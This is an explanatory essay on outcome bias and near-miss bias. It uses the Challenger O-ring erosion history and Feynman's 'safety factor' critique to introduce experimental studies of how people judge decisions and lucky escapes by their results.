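# Outcome bias and the difference between resilient and vulnerable near misses

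## Near misses, safeguards and the Challenger O-rings

A near miss is an event that could well have caused harm but did not. Organisations that run dangerous systems review their near misses to try to find weaknesses before anyone is killed. A known mistake in these reviews is to conclude that a system is safe because nobody got hurt, even if only luck prevented the harm. Psychologists have studied the habits of judgement behind this mistake since the 1980s. It can occur wherever people must decide whether to carry on after a scare, for example when launching rockets or testing AI systems. One of the best-documented cases concerns the rubber seals in the boosters of the US space shuttle.

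### Eroded seals and a "safety factor of three"

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster's motor from stacked steel segments and sealed each joint between segments (a "field joint") with two rubber O-rings. Putty in the joint was meant to shield the rings from the heat of the burning fuel. At ignition, the rising pressure would push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it. If that ring failed, a secondary ring behind it would take over. A similar pair of rings sealed the joint at the nozzle.

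On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and its crew of seven died. In its chapter *The Cause of the Accident* (1986), the presidential commission that investigated the loss traced it to the destruction of the seals in one field joint of the right booster.

The seals had given trouble for years. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recounts in *An Accident Rooted in History*. But on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). The flight landed safely, and the managers who cleared the next one for launch did not discuss the damage. Gas eroded at least one ring on 11 of the 15 flights between February 1984 and mid-January 1986, according to the flight-by-flight record in the Commission's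 appendix *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, and all 15 landed safely. Over the same period, the reviews described erosion in increasingly relaxed terms. NASA's booster managers first called some erosion "acceptable" in March 1984 and "allowable" that September. A year later they simply noted that it was within their "experience base".

Flight 51-C, in January 1985, mattered most in the later argument. Its seals were at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any flight before. Gas burned 0.038 inches into a primary ring in one field joint and blew soot past it. Thiokol had meanwhile cut pieces out of test rings to find out how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal. In testimony that appears in the Commission's chapter *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a Thiokol senior vice president put the limit at 0.125 inches, a little over three times the depth of the burn on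 51-C.

That ratio came up again on the evening before the Challenger launch. The forecast put the seals at about 29°F (−2°C), and Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers left the conference call to confer, then returned and recommended launching. Their written case, which the engineer Roger Boisjoly reproduces in *Telecon Meeting*, included the point that the rings could lose three times as much rubber as they had lost on 51-C. Officials called this margin "a safety factor of three".

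### Feynman's objection

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, argued in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), that officials had misused the engineering term "safety factor". Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for unforeseen loads and flaws in the material. If a beam cracks one third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three just because the beam did not break. Likewise, Thiokol had not designed the rings to erode, and Feynman wrote that erosion "was not something from which safety can be inferred."

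(He gives the test result a little differently, as the depth at which a cut ring failed; the testimony gives a depth at which it still sealed. His argument works with either.)

A safety factor compares the load a structure can bear with the worst load its engineers expect. The officials instead compared the erosion a ring could withstand with the erosion on a single flight, 51-C. Their ratio was a valid safety factor only if the burn on that flight was close to the deepest possible, which nobody could know because erosion varied from flight to flight and joint to joint for reasons nobody understood. Feynman saw no reason to be confident that the next burn would not be three times as deep.

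Thiokol had calculated the deepest possible burn, but the calculation relied partly on a curve fitted to data, and some of the data points were twice the fitted value. Feynman concluded that a burn twice as deep as predicted would not be surprising, even without the other uncertainties.

At the hearings, Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, told the Presidential Commission that the margin was "a factor of two and a half". He was comparing 0.125 inches with the 0.053 inches of 1981, the deepest burn in a field joint up to then. A questioner replied that the launch reviews had relied on a much thinner margin of about five per cent, between a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches and a test in which a ring sealed with 0.095 inches gone. Later tests raised the 0.095 inches to 0.125, but even that is only about 1.4 times the predicted worst case. The margin looked comfortable only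 when it was measured against the worst burn so far rather than the worst burn that could happen.

A burn far deeper than the predicted worst case had already occurred. On flight 51-B, in April 1985, the primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and gas ate 0.171 inches into it. That was four and a half times the burn on 51-C, and more than Thiokol had cut out of its test rings. The secondary ring held, though it lost 0.032 inches. NASA's explanation was that technicians had tested that joint for leaks at too low a pressure, so the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, and that a higher test pressure would expose such a ring in future. This was a reasonable answer about one joint, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, put it to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had been so wrong for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joints was at least suspect too. Mulloy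 replied that the field joints were already tested at the higher pressure. That test addresses one way a ring can fail, but it does not make the erosion analysis more reliable.

The test with the cut rings gave the officials real evidence that a seated ring can lose a good deal of rubber and still seal. But Boisjoly, who had argued against the launch, objects that the engineers' worry that evening was whether cold, stiff rings would seat before the gas destroyed them. A margin against erosion does not help if the ring has not closed the gap. In 1985 Thiokol had run a bench test in which the metal pulled away from a ring at about the rate of a real joint. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

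Feynman also had a shorter version of his complaint. In Russian roulette, he wrote, the fact that the first shot went off safely "is little comfort for the next". (How much comfort, exactly, is a matter of probability, and the answer is not always zero.)

### Safeguards, challenges and lucky escapes

The hazard was hot gas. A *safeguard* is a technical measure, a rule or an assigned person meant to stop a hazard from causing harm, and the boosters had all three. The putty and the O-rings were technical measures. After 51-B, NASA added a rule, a "launch constraint", that barred launches until reviewers had dealt with the seal problem. Mulloy was the person assigned to apply it, and he waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's.

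A *challenge* occurs when a hazard reaches a safeguard and the safeguard must work. A safeguard can go through many harmless flights without a challenge. If the primary ring seals at once, hot gas never reaches the secondary ring, so the safe landing is no evidence of whether the secondary ring would have held. On 51-B, gas reached the secondary ring, and the ring held.

A *lucky escape* is a near miss in which chance, not a working safeguard, prevented the harm. Mild weather is the clearest candidate for that kind of luck in the shuttle's earlier flights. NASA had no launch rule about the temperature of the joints, as Mulloy pointed out when he objected to the engineers' advice. If cold makes a leak more likely, as the flight record suggests, then those flights were safe partly because the Florida mornings happened to be mild.

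Some near misses are hard to classify as either resilient or vulnerable. On 51-C the primary ring did seal in the end, so a safeguard worked. But Boisjoly described such a joint as a race between the ring closing the gap and the gas eroding the ring, and the ring's lead depended on the temperature and on holes in the putty that nobody controlled. The safeguard and luck both seem to have contributed to the safe outcome.

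The term "near miss" has two uses. Engineers and accident investigators tend to apply it to any close call that does no harm, including one that a safeguard stopped. Psychological studies use it only for escapes by chance, so their "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses are two ways of interpreting a lucky escape. It is more convenient to use "near miss" in the wide sense and "lucky escape" for an escape by chance.

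### Three questions about a harmless flight

A reviewer looking back at a flight like 51-C can ask whether the decision to launch was good, what prevented harm, and how likely harm is next time. People often answer all three by pointing to the safe landing, but the questions are separate, and in some shuttle cases the answers diverge.

Whether a decision was good depends on what the deciders knew, or could have found out, when they made it. The Presidential Commission applied roughly this standard to the Challenger launch. It called the decision flawed because the people who made it did not know the recent history of the seals, or that Thiokol had at first advised against the launch and that its engineers still opposed it. In August 1985, NASA headquarters had received a briefing on the seal erosion that the Commission found detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. Five more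 shuttles flew without a fix and landed safely. If the Commission is right, those launches were also mistakes. A reviewer who judged by results would fault only the sixth launch, Challenger's. That would be outcome bias, which means rating a decision as better or worse because of its result when the result adds no information about the decision's quality.

The Commission knew the outcome, which can make earlier decisions look worse than they were. Its judgment can be partly checked against warnings given before the accident. In a memorandum of 31 July 1985, Boisjoly told Thiokol's vice president of engineering that a failure like the one on 51-B could lead to loss of life if it happened in a field joint.

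To find out what prevented harm in a near miss, someone has to examine the physical evidence. Shuttle flight 51-B launched on 29 April 1985, but engineers did not open its damaged nozzle joint until 25 June, eight weeks later. Another shuttle had flown by then.

Feynman found that NASA's engineers and managers disagreed widely about the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

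Knowing what stopped the harm does not settle this either. On 51-B a safeguard, the secondary ring at the nozzle, stopped it, but Boisjoly was more frightened afterwards than before. In a field joint, the metal parts bend away from each other as the pressure rises, and the secondary ring may no longer seal the joint. NASA engineers had warned of this by 1979, and in 1982 NASA stopped classing the field joint's secondary ring as a dependable backup. The nozzle ring's success was therefore poor evidence about the secondary rings in the field joints, where Boisjoly called the outcome "a jump ball".

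### When harmless flights are evidence

Feynman accepted that the absence of harm can sometimes be evidence of safety. He relied on flight history himself, citing the launch range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights. He also argued that if the true risk were substantial, a run of flights would include troubles and near failures, as the shuttle's flights had.

The temperature record shows how flights without seal damage can be informative. On the eve of the launch, managers compared only the flights on which heat had damaged the seals. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and no pattern stood out. When the Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights, the link between cold and damage became clear. Three of the 20 flights with seals at 66°F or warmer had damage, as did all four flights at 63°F or colder. These figures match the damage to field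 joints, the kind of joint that failed on Challenger.

But a record of successes can also set an impossible standard of proof for anyone who wants to stop a launch. Thiokol's vice president of engineering testified that his side ended up that evening trying to prove that the motor would not work, and could not do it. Feynman told Boisjoly at the hearings that if the engineers had proved that all the cold seals would fail, they would have been wrong, because five of them held on Challenger's last flight.

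## Outcome bias: judging a decision by its result

People often judge decisions by their results, and this is not always a mistake. If an adviser loses all of a friend's savings, it is reasonable to suspect the advice was bad, even without having seen it. Whether the result is a fair guide depends on what else the judge knows.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

A rating that depends on the result shows outcome bias only if the result adds no information about the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey (1988) pointed out in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that a result may be a clue to something the decider knew, so they told people everything relevant that the decider knew, as well as the result. If people still rate the same decision higher after a good result than after a bad one, the difference is outcome bias.

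*Hindsight bias* is the mistake of believing, after learning a result, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He gave people short scenarios, told them how each one ended, and asked what probability somebody who did not know the ending would have given it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave.

Outcome bias and hindsight bias can each occur without the other. Suppose a surgeon reads a patient's notes, estimates an 8 per cent risk of death from an operation, and operates. The patient dies, and two colleagues, Anna and Ben, review the case. Anna accepts that the risk was 8 per cent and that nobody could have known more. She shows only outcome bias, because she marks the decision down when she would have approved of it if the patient had lived. Ben shows hindsight bias, because he thinks the notes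 pointed to a risk of 20 per cent, although colleagues who read the same notes without knowing the outcome also estimate 8 per cent. He doesn't show outcome bias, because he judges surgeons by the estimates they make in good faith and gives the decision the same rating he would have given it if the patient had lived.

In real reviews, hindsight bias and outcome bias probably tend to occur together, because someone who thinks a death was foreseeable has a reason to think worse of the decision. Baron and Hershey wanted to measure the direct effect of the result on the rating, apart from any effect it has by changing how likely the result seems to have been. So they stated the probabilities in their cases, or otherwise limited what subjects could infer about them.

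### Five experiments on surgery and gambling

All the subjects were students. The table's last column gives the average rating after a good result minus the average rating after a bad one.

| Experiment | Students | Decisions | What they rated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Surgery, medical tests | Quality of the decision, −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Surgery, medical tests | Quality of the decision, −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, by type of case |
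| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money | Quality of the decision, −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Surgery, medical tests | Quality of the decision, −30 to 30 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 25 of the 29 | Surgery, medical tests | Physician's future competence, 0 to 100 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 111 | Choices between card decks | Willingness to let another student choose | Counts below |

The best-known case comes from Experiment 1. A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other. Each student rated the decision in both versions, with other cases in between, on a scale from 3 (the decision was clearly correct and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (the decision was inexcusable).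 The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

Across the seven matched pairs of cases, students rated the version with the good result higher 44 per cent of the time and lower 9 per cent. The rest were ties, partly because many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

In one case from Experiment 2, a woman has a 5 per cent chance of a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed not to treat it unless the probability reaches 20 per cent. An X-ray would detect 80 per cent of cancers and give a false alarm in 20 per cent of healthy patients. Even a positive X-ray would raise her probability only to about 17 per cent, so it could not change the treatment, and the physician is right to skip it. The students still gave skipping the X-ray a negative rating, and rated it much lower if the woman turned out to have cancer (−9.3) than if she did not (−1.0),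 although the X-ray could not have helped her in either case.

In the medical cases, readers could suspect that the physician knew something they did not. Experiment 3 removed that possibility by using bets on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300. The students rated his choice at 7.5 on average when he gambled and won, and at −6.5 when he gambled and lost. Their ratings also differed when he took the certain $200, depending on what would have happened if he had gambled. They rated that choice at 15.1 when they learned that he would have lost, and at 9.3 when they learned that he would have won.

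"A bad decision" can also mean one that turned out badly, and students who read it that way were answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. In Experiment 4, Baron and Hershey asked at the end whether the result *should* count, and used a student's ratings only if the student said no. They also asked students to predict the physician's competence, having explained that other hospital staff performed the operations, so that a death could not reflect the physician's clumsy surgery. The gap was smaller than in the earlier experiments but still appeared on both scales.

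### Trusting the lucky student

Experiment 5 is the most interesting for near misses because it includes a measurement from before the result. The students imagined a partner who would choose card decks for both of them. A red card won each of them $20, and a black card won nothing. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. The partner used one deck and then the other, and either won both times or lost both times. Each student read only one version. Before and after reading it, they stated how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to let the partner make two more choices.

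After the wins, 18 of 56 students became more willing to hand over the choice and one became less willing. After the losses, five of 55 became more willing and 20 less. The other 67 did not change. So good luck raised trust and bad luck lowered it. The comparison is imperfect because the students gave their first answer before hearing either the partner's choices or the results. But the other four experiments compare only good results with bad ones, so they cannot separate the credit people give for good luck from the blame they give for bad luck. That distinction matters here because people misjudge near misses by giving credit for good luck.

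In the versions that began with the mystery deck, the first draw was evidence about the deck's mix of red and black cards. If every mix was equally likely to begin with, drawing a red card raised the chance of red on the next draw from a half to about two-thirds, so a partner who won with the mystery deck should have stayed with it. The partner in the story always switched, which was a mistake after a win and correct after a loss. The students trusted the winning partner more, even though the losing partner had made the better decision.

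### What the students said about results

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in Experiment 1 whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven who said no showed the bias anyway. Four of the eight said that they had not taken the result into account, and all four had on average given higher ratings to the good results. (With seven pairs of cases each, one or two of them could have done so by accident.)

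In Experiment 4, a minority defended using results to judge decisions. Some treated luck as a personal trait, like the student who wrote that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions." Others followed the rule that results are a sign of how well someone decided. Baron and Hershey think this rule is generally good, but that people learn it so thoroughly that they apply it where it cannot work.

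Baron and Hershey also suspected that a result draws attention to the arguments that fit it, so that a death makes the 8 per cent risk seem more important. The evidence was mixed. In Experiment 2, students gave more weight to the arguments that matched the result when a physician had decided on surgery, but not when a patient had. Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference.

### A larger replication

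Twenty undergraduates are a small sample for a finding that other researchers have cited well over a thousand times. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case from Experiment 1 with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study, publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data.

They also changed the design so that each participant read only one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants therefore could not repeat an earlier rating from memory or guess the study's purpose by comparing versions. This design is also closer to real life, where a reviewer sees only one outcome.

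| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Effect size (*d*) | *d* for the same case in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The effect size *d* is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. By convention, 0.8 or more is large. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the last two columns too closely, because the designs differ. Their participants also had to answer four questions about the story correctly before rating it, including whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn extra attention to the result. Still, the effect clearly exists outside one campus. The 1988 data for the patient's decision could not have shown that alone, because the uncertainty range around 0.21 includes zero.

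Unlike in the original study, most people told Aiyer and colleagues that the result should count in evaluating the decision. Only 44 of 705 answered "definitely not" or the next option up. (A sentence in the paper's discussion mistakenly describes these 44 as the people who thought results important.) These 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), though the size of the gap is uncertain with so few people.

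The Pennsylvania students mostly rejected a principle that the online participants mostly endorsed, plausibly because the students had seen both endings. Someone who has just rated the same decision twice can see that only luck differed, but nothing prompts that thought in someone who has read a single story about a man who died on the operating table. Participants who sincerely think that results are part of what makes a decision good are not making a mistake by their own standard. They disagree with decision theorists about what "good" means, or they have not thought about it. Calling this a bias depends on accepting that a decision should be judged by what the decider could know.

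Aiyer and colleagues also tested whether judgements of responsibility explain the effect. They expected participants to hold the decider more responsible after a failure, but responsibility averaged 5.51 after failure and 6.01 after success on a scale from 1 to 7. These judgements did not explain the gap in ratings. The only measure that helped explain that gap was whether participants thought that most people would have gone ahead with the operation. They thought so a little more after a success, and this accounted for roughly 15 per cent of the effect in an analysis that was not part of the registered plan.

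### Anaesthetists reviewing other anaesthetists

Lay people rating a paragraph about surgery have no medical training and nothing at stake. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge care, using 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. The anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

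When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one, the share rose by 28 points. Severity had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs. These are large shifts for experts judging cases in their own field, and hospital review panels have to answer the same kind of question.

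Part of the shift may have been rational. The reviewers had only short case summaries, and a permanent injury might be a clue to details that the summary left out, such as how long a problem went unnoticed. In this study the clue was false, because the researchers had invented half of the injuries, but the reviewers could not know that. It is safe to conclude that at least one rating in many of the pairs was wrong about the care, even if the reviewer who gave it reasoned well.

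Aiyer and colleagues describe a similar bias in peer review. Reviewers received manuscripts that were identical except that some reported a positive finding and others did not, and they were more likely to recommend publishing the positive version.

### Basketball coaches after close games

Coaches don't have this gap in their knowledge when they review their own decisions. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied what professional basketball coaches do after very close games. A team that wins by a point has played about as well as a team that loses by a point, and the difference is mostly chance. If coaches learned only from how well their team played, they would change their strategy about equally often after either result.

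Coaches changed their starting line-up more often after the losses, even when they should have expected to lose and even when the loss was due to things outside the team's control. According to an account on the website Behavioral Scientist, the study covered over 20,000 games, and coaches were 17 per cent more likely to change their line-up after a close loss. One test used the opponents' free throws, which the defending team can barely affect. According to a summary in Dawn's *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (2014), when opponents made 80 per cent of their free throws instead of 70, the coach became half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up. This effect is tiny, but there would be none if coaches ignored luck.

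Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same jump between narrow wins and narrow losses in the men's professional league, the top women's league, college basketball and American football. They call the bias "credible and robust", although it has weakened over time in some of their data. Lefgren and colleagues had already reported the pattern among football coaches in a 2011 working paper.

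Coaches might know that a loss was bad luck and change the line-up to look active to owners who may fire them. The outcome bias would then belong to the owners, and the data cannot easily exclude this explanation. But the changes do not seem to help the team. BYU News, the news service of the economists' university, reports their estimate that hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per season.

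The title of the study refers to the other half of the pattern, which is the half that resembles a near miss. Coaches react too little to narrow wins, particularly in games that they should have won easily. A strong team that scrapes past a weak one has received a warning, and because the game counts as a win the coach tends to leave things alone. (Experiments on near misses test the same reaction where the stakes are safety.)

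### The case for judging by results

Someone who judges by results has a decent argument available, and Baron and Hershey accept it within limits. It goes like this:

1. The quality of a decision depends on what the decider knew, or could have found out, about the odds and the stakes.
2. The evaluator often does not know these things.
3. Bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do.
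4. So, for this evaluator, a bad result is a reason to think that the decision was probably bad, and a good result is a reason to think that it was probably good.

The first premise is common ground. It is the reason why a result can fail to be relevant at all.

Voters, shareholders and patients' families rarely see what the decider saw. Baron and Hershey call the facts that only the decider has "actor information", and they use the idea to criticise earlier research. In one study, nurses read about another nurse who had left a bed rail down. The patient fell out of bed in some versions but not in others, and the readers judged the nurse more harshly after a fall. Unlike the readers, the nurse in the story could see how alert or restless the patient was, so a fall may have been a fair clue that leaving the rail down was reckless. The study therefore does not show whether the readers were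 biased or made a sensible inference.

How much support the third premise provides depends on the numbers. As an invented example, suppose that a hospital makes 100 sound decisions to operate, each with a 2 per cent risk of death, and 100 rash ones, each with a 10 per cent risk. On average, two patients will die after sound decisions and ten after rash ones. A relative who knows only that the patient died should therefore put the chance that the decision was rash at ten in twelve, or 83 per cent, up from 50 per cent. A relative who knows only that the patient lived should put it at 48 per cent, because 90 of the 188 survivors had rash operations.

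Where harm is unusual even after a bad decision, a death is strong evidence that the decision was bad, but a survival is almost no evidence that it was good. Pointing out that nobody got hurt is therefore a weak defense of a risky decision.

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, returned to the question of when judging a decision by its outcome is justified. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, summarises their criticism as a claim that research on the practice had failed to show that it is a bias. This fits the condition they had set in 1988, that a test for bias must first give the judge everything relevant that the decider knew. An experiment that hides some of that information, like the one with the bed rail, cannot meet this condition.

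Lipshitz objects that their argument is a probabilistic version of the fallacy of "affirming the consequent", which reasons that because bad decisions lead to bad results and this result was bad, the decision must have been bad. That deduction is invalid. But the probabilistic version claims only that a bad result makes a bad decision more likely than it was before, and the hospital example shows that this can be right. It would be a mistake to treat "more likely" as "proven", or to forget how common bad decisions were to begin with. Lipshitz also argues that psychologists can study how people judge by results without settling whether it is a bias, which seems fair.

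Baron and Hershey accept two other uses for results. People who repeatedly draw cards from a deck whose mix they don't know learn about the deck, so a result can improve the next decision even if it has no bearing on the quality of the last one. When decision makers have reasons to lie about what they knew, a result may also be better evidence than their testimony.

### When the reviewer has the full record

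The argument fails for a reviewer who has the full record, because the second premise is no longer true. Suppose the relative in the hospital example obtains the patient's file, and it shows that the decision was one of the sound ones, with a 2 per cent risk. The death was evidence only because it helped to distinguish sound decisions from rash ones, and the file has already done that. The chance that the decision was rash is now zero, and would be even if the patient had lived. Likewise, if the file shows that the decision was rash, the patient's survival does not make it any less so.

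In symbols, let *Q* be the quality of the decision, *R* the record and *O* the result. If the record settles the quality of the decision, then

P(*Q* | *R*, *O*) = P(*Q* | *R*).

When the record of a decision has gaps, the result still deserves some weight, roughly in proportion to what is missing. A reviewer may also have good reason to distrust the record. Baron and Hershey considered whether their subjects might not have believed that the physician knew only what they did, and concluded that the ratings would still be biased unless the subjects had a good reason for disbelief. If the stated risk was 8 per cent, a patient's death is not a good reason to think the physician knew more, since 8 per cent of patients are expected to die.

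The case is different if the stated risk was tiny, like the NASA managers' 1 in 100,000 per flight. The loss of a shuttle so early in the programme was strong evidence that this figure was wrong. It was weaker evidence about whether the managers were at fault for believing it, because that depends on how they arrived at the figure and what their engineers had told them. A result can therefore help a reviewer ask a better question, but the reviewer still has to use the record to answer it.

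Hindsight bias can affect how people read the record itself. PSNet, the patient-safety website of a US government health agency, notes that radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret the same chest X-ray differently from those who do not. A complete file therefore does not guarantee an unbiased reading. PSNet advises keeping the result from the people who classify the error. Where that is impossible, documents from before the event are the safest guide, such as Boisjoly's warning about the seals six months before the Challenger disaster.

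Reviewers inside an organisation can usually get the record of their own decisions, so they seldom have the relative's excuse of lacking it. But they have less reason to look at it when nothing went wrong. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. With limited time, this may be a sensible way to choose what to investigate, but it means decisions with harmless outcomes are judged by those outcomes, even when better evidence is already in the files, as it was at NASA in the months before Challenger.

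## How a lucky escape comes to count as a success

After each shuttle flight, NASA's reviewers had to judge the decisions behind it and decide whether to fly again. Outcome bias distorts the judgement of past decisions. *Near-miss bias* is the tendency to treat a lucky escape as a success, and it also distorts the view of the next risk by making people feel safer than the facts justify.

People can show near-miss bias without judging anyone's decision. Suppose a hurricane heads for a town but turns out to sea a few hours before landfall. A homeowner there has made no decision to judge, but she shows the bias if she worries less about the next hurricane because this one missed, even though her house, the coast and the climate haven't changed.

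In an organisation, the two biases can compound. A manager who adds a lucky escape to the list of successes can then cite that list as a reason to carry on. NASA's booster managers did something like this with the eroded O-rings.

### Three endings to a space mission

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people judge a near miss and what they do next. The near misses they studied were all lucky escapes.

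In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failed mission. They gave similar ratings to the manager who succeeded and the manager who escaped by chance, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure. The pattern held for both the students and the NASA group, though one might expect people from an agency that had lost two shuttles to judge a lucky escape more harshly than students would.

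If the participants knew everything relevant that the manager knew, they should have rated the manager the same in all three versions. In that case they were right to treat the success and the escape alike, and rating the manager lower after the failure was ordinary outcome bias. If they suspected that they were missing something, they could reasonably use the ending as a clue, like the relative in the hospital example. But then the escape should have lowered the manager's rating as much as the failure did.

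We can see why by reusing the invented numbers from the hospital example. Suppose 100 sound managers and 100 rash managers each run a mission. A dangerous fault develops in two of the sound managers' missions and ten of the rash managers' missions, and half of these faults destroy the mission by chance.

| How the mission ended | Sound managers | Rash managers | Chance that the manager was rash |
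|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 98 | 90 | 48% |
| Fault, lucky escape | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Fault, mission lost | 1 | 5 | 83% |

A lucky escape is just as strong a sign of a rash manager as a lost mission, because both begin with the same fault and only chance separates them. So the participants had no reason to mark the manager down for the failure but not the escape, whether or not they thought they had the full story.

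This argument depends on the escape being pure luck. A careful manager might leave a margin that turns some would-be disasters into scares, and then an escape would be partly to her credit. The argument also assumes that results matter only as evidence. When Aiyer and colleagues repeated the heart-surgery case, most participants thought that a good result is part of what makes a decision good. Someone who holds that view will not accept the argument.

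Dillon and Tinsley's main concern was that if nobody holds a manager to account for an escape, both the manager and the organisation lose a chance to learn from it.

### One extra paragraph

The ratings show how people judge a lucky escape afterward. In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley studied what people choose next. They found that participants who received near-miss information favored a riskier option than participants who did not, because they perceived the risk as lower.

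Dillon and Tinsley published screens from their simulation alongside the paper. Participants entered each day's operations on a main screen, which had buttons for calling up information. They could see estimates of wheel damage, and an introductory page described the payoffs for students. In Experiment 2, all participants read data about failures, after which only the near-miss group read an additional paragraph.

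The groups had the same failure data, so any difference between their choices beyond chance has to come from that paragraph. But the near-miss information came at the end of the passage, so it was probably still fresh in participants' minds when they chose. Some may also have taken it as a hint, because people tend to assume that an experimenter would not mention past escapes unless they mattered. A real manager, by contrast, hears about an old escape among many other facts, often months later.

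### Felt risk and calculated risk

Engineers and insurers usually calculate risk by multiplying the probability of harm by its cost. Suppose a house has a 2 per cent chance each year of a flood that would do $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, so an insurance policy for $1,500 is a good buy. Then a storm that would have flooded the house turns away by chance. The owner would still put the probability at 2 per cent and the damage at $100,000, so her calculated risk has not changed. But her felt risk has dropped. When the renewal notice arrives, $1,500 seems like a lot to pay for a flood that never comes, and she cancels the policy.

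Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people in their studies perceived less risk after reading about earlier near misses, although they did not necessarily lower their estimate of the statistical probability of failure. They preferred this to several rival explanations, including Bayesian updating, in which people revise a probability in proportion to the strength of new evidence. On that explanation, participants would have concluded from the earlier escapes that the system was sturdier than the failure data suggested, and lowered their estimate. Whether such a conclusion can be rational depends on what the escapes reveal about the system.

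They speculate that the two kinds of risk come from different kinds of thinking. *Associative* processing links a situation to similar memories and the feelings that go with them. *Rule-based* processing works through explicit steps, such as multiplying a probability by a loss. An escape leaves a memory of a hazard that did no harm. When a similar hazard appears, that memory brings back a feeling of safety but does not change the calculated risk.

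The distinction is hard to test. A participant who says that the chance of failure is unchanged may only be repeating the figure the experimenter just gave her. She could privately believe that the figure is too high for a system that keeps surviving, which would mean she updated her estimate without reporting it. Stronger evidence would come from changing the stated probability and checking whether the near-miss information still affects choices.

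### Insurance and evacuation

In the first of two studies in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), participants decided whether to buy flood insurance. Those who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy it. According to a press release on Newswise, they chose less cover, and some chose none.

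The pattern appeared both in the general public and in a group that the press release calls experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. Dillon and colleagues describe this group only as people with specific interests in those subjects, so the result does not show that the most experienced professionals would make the mistake. It does make it less likely that the bias comes simply from never having thought about risk. The findings on NASA staff in the 2008 study and on anaesthetists who judged care by the injury support the same conclusion.

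In the second study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. The researchers told them the probability that it would do damage, and varied that figure. Near-miss information still strongly affected their choices, though it should have had much less influence if it worked only by helping people guess an unknown probability. This supports the idea that feelings drive the choice, but participants may not have believed the figure.

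In the press release, Dillon suggests that people may accept that an escape depended on chance and still come to see a good outcome as "more of a sure thing". If so, telling people they were lucky may not be enough, since they already know it. The researchers suggest that people may need explicit teaching to counteract their gut feelings.

### Danger, optimism or neglected statistics

Dillon's *Close encounters*, a later article on natural hazards, attributes the feeling involved to perceived danger. On this view, a near miss affects people's memory and makes a hazard's consequences seem less serious, but people do not reassess how likely the hazard is.

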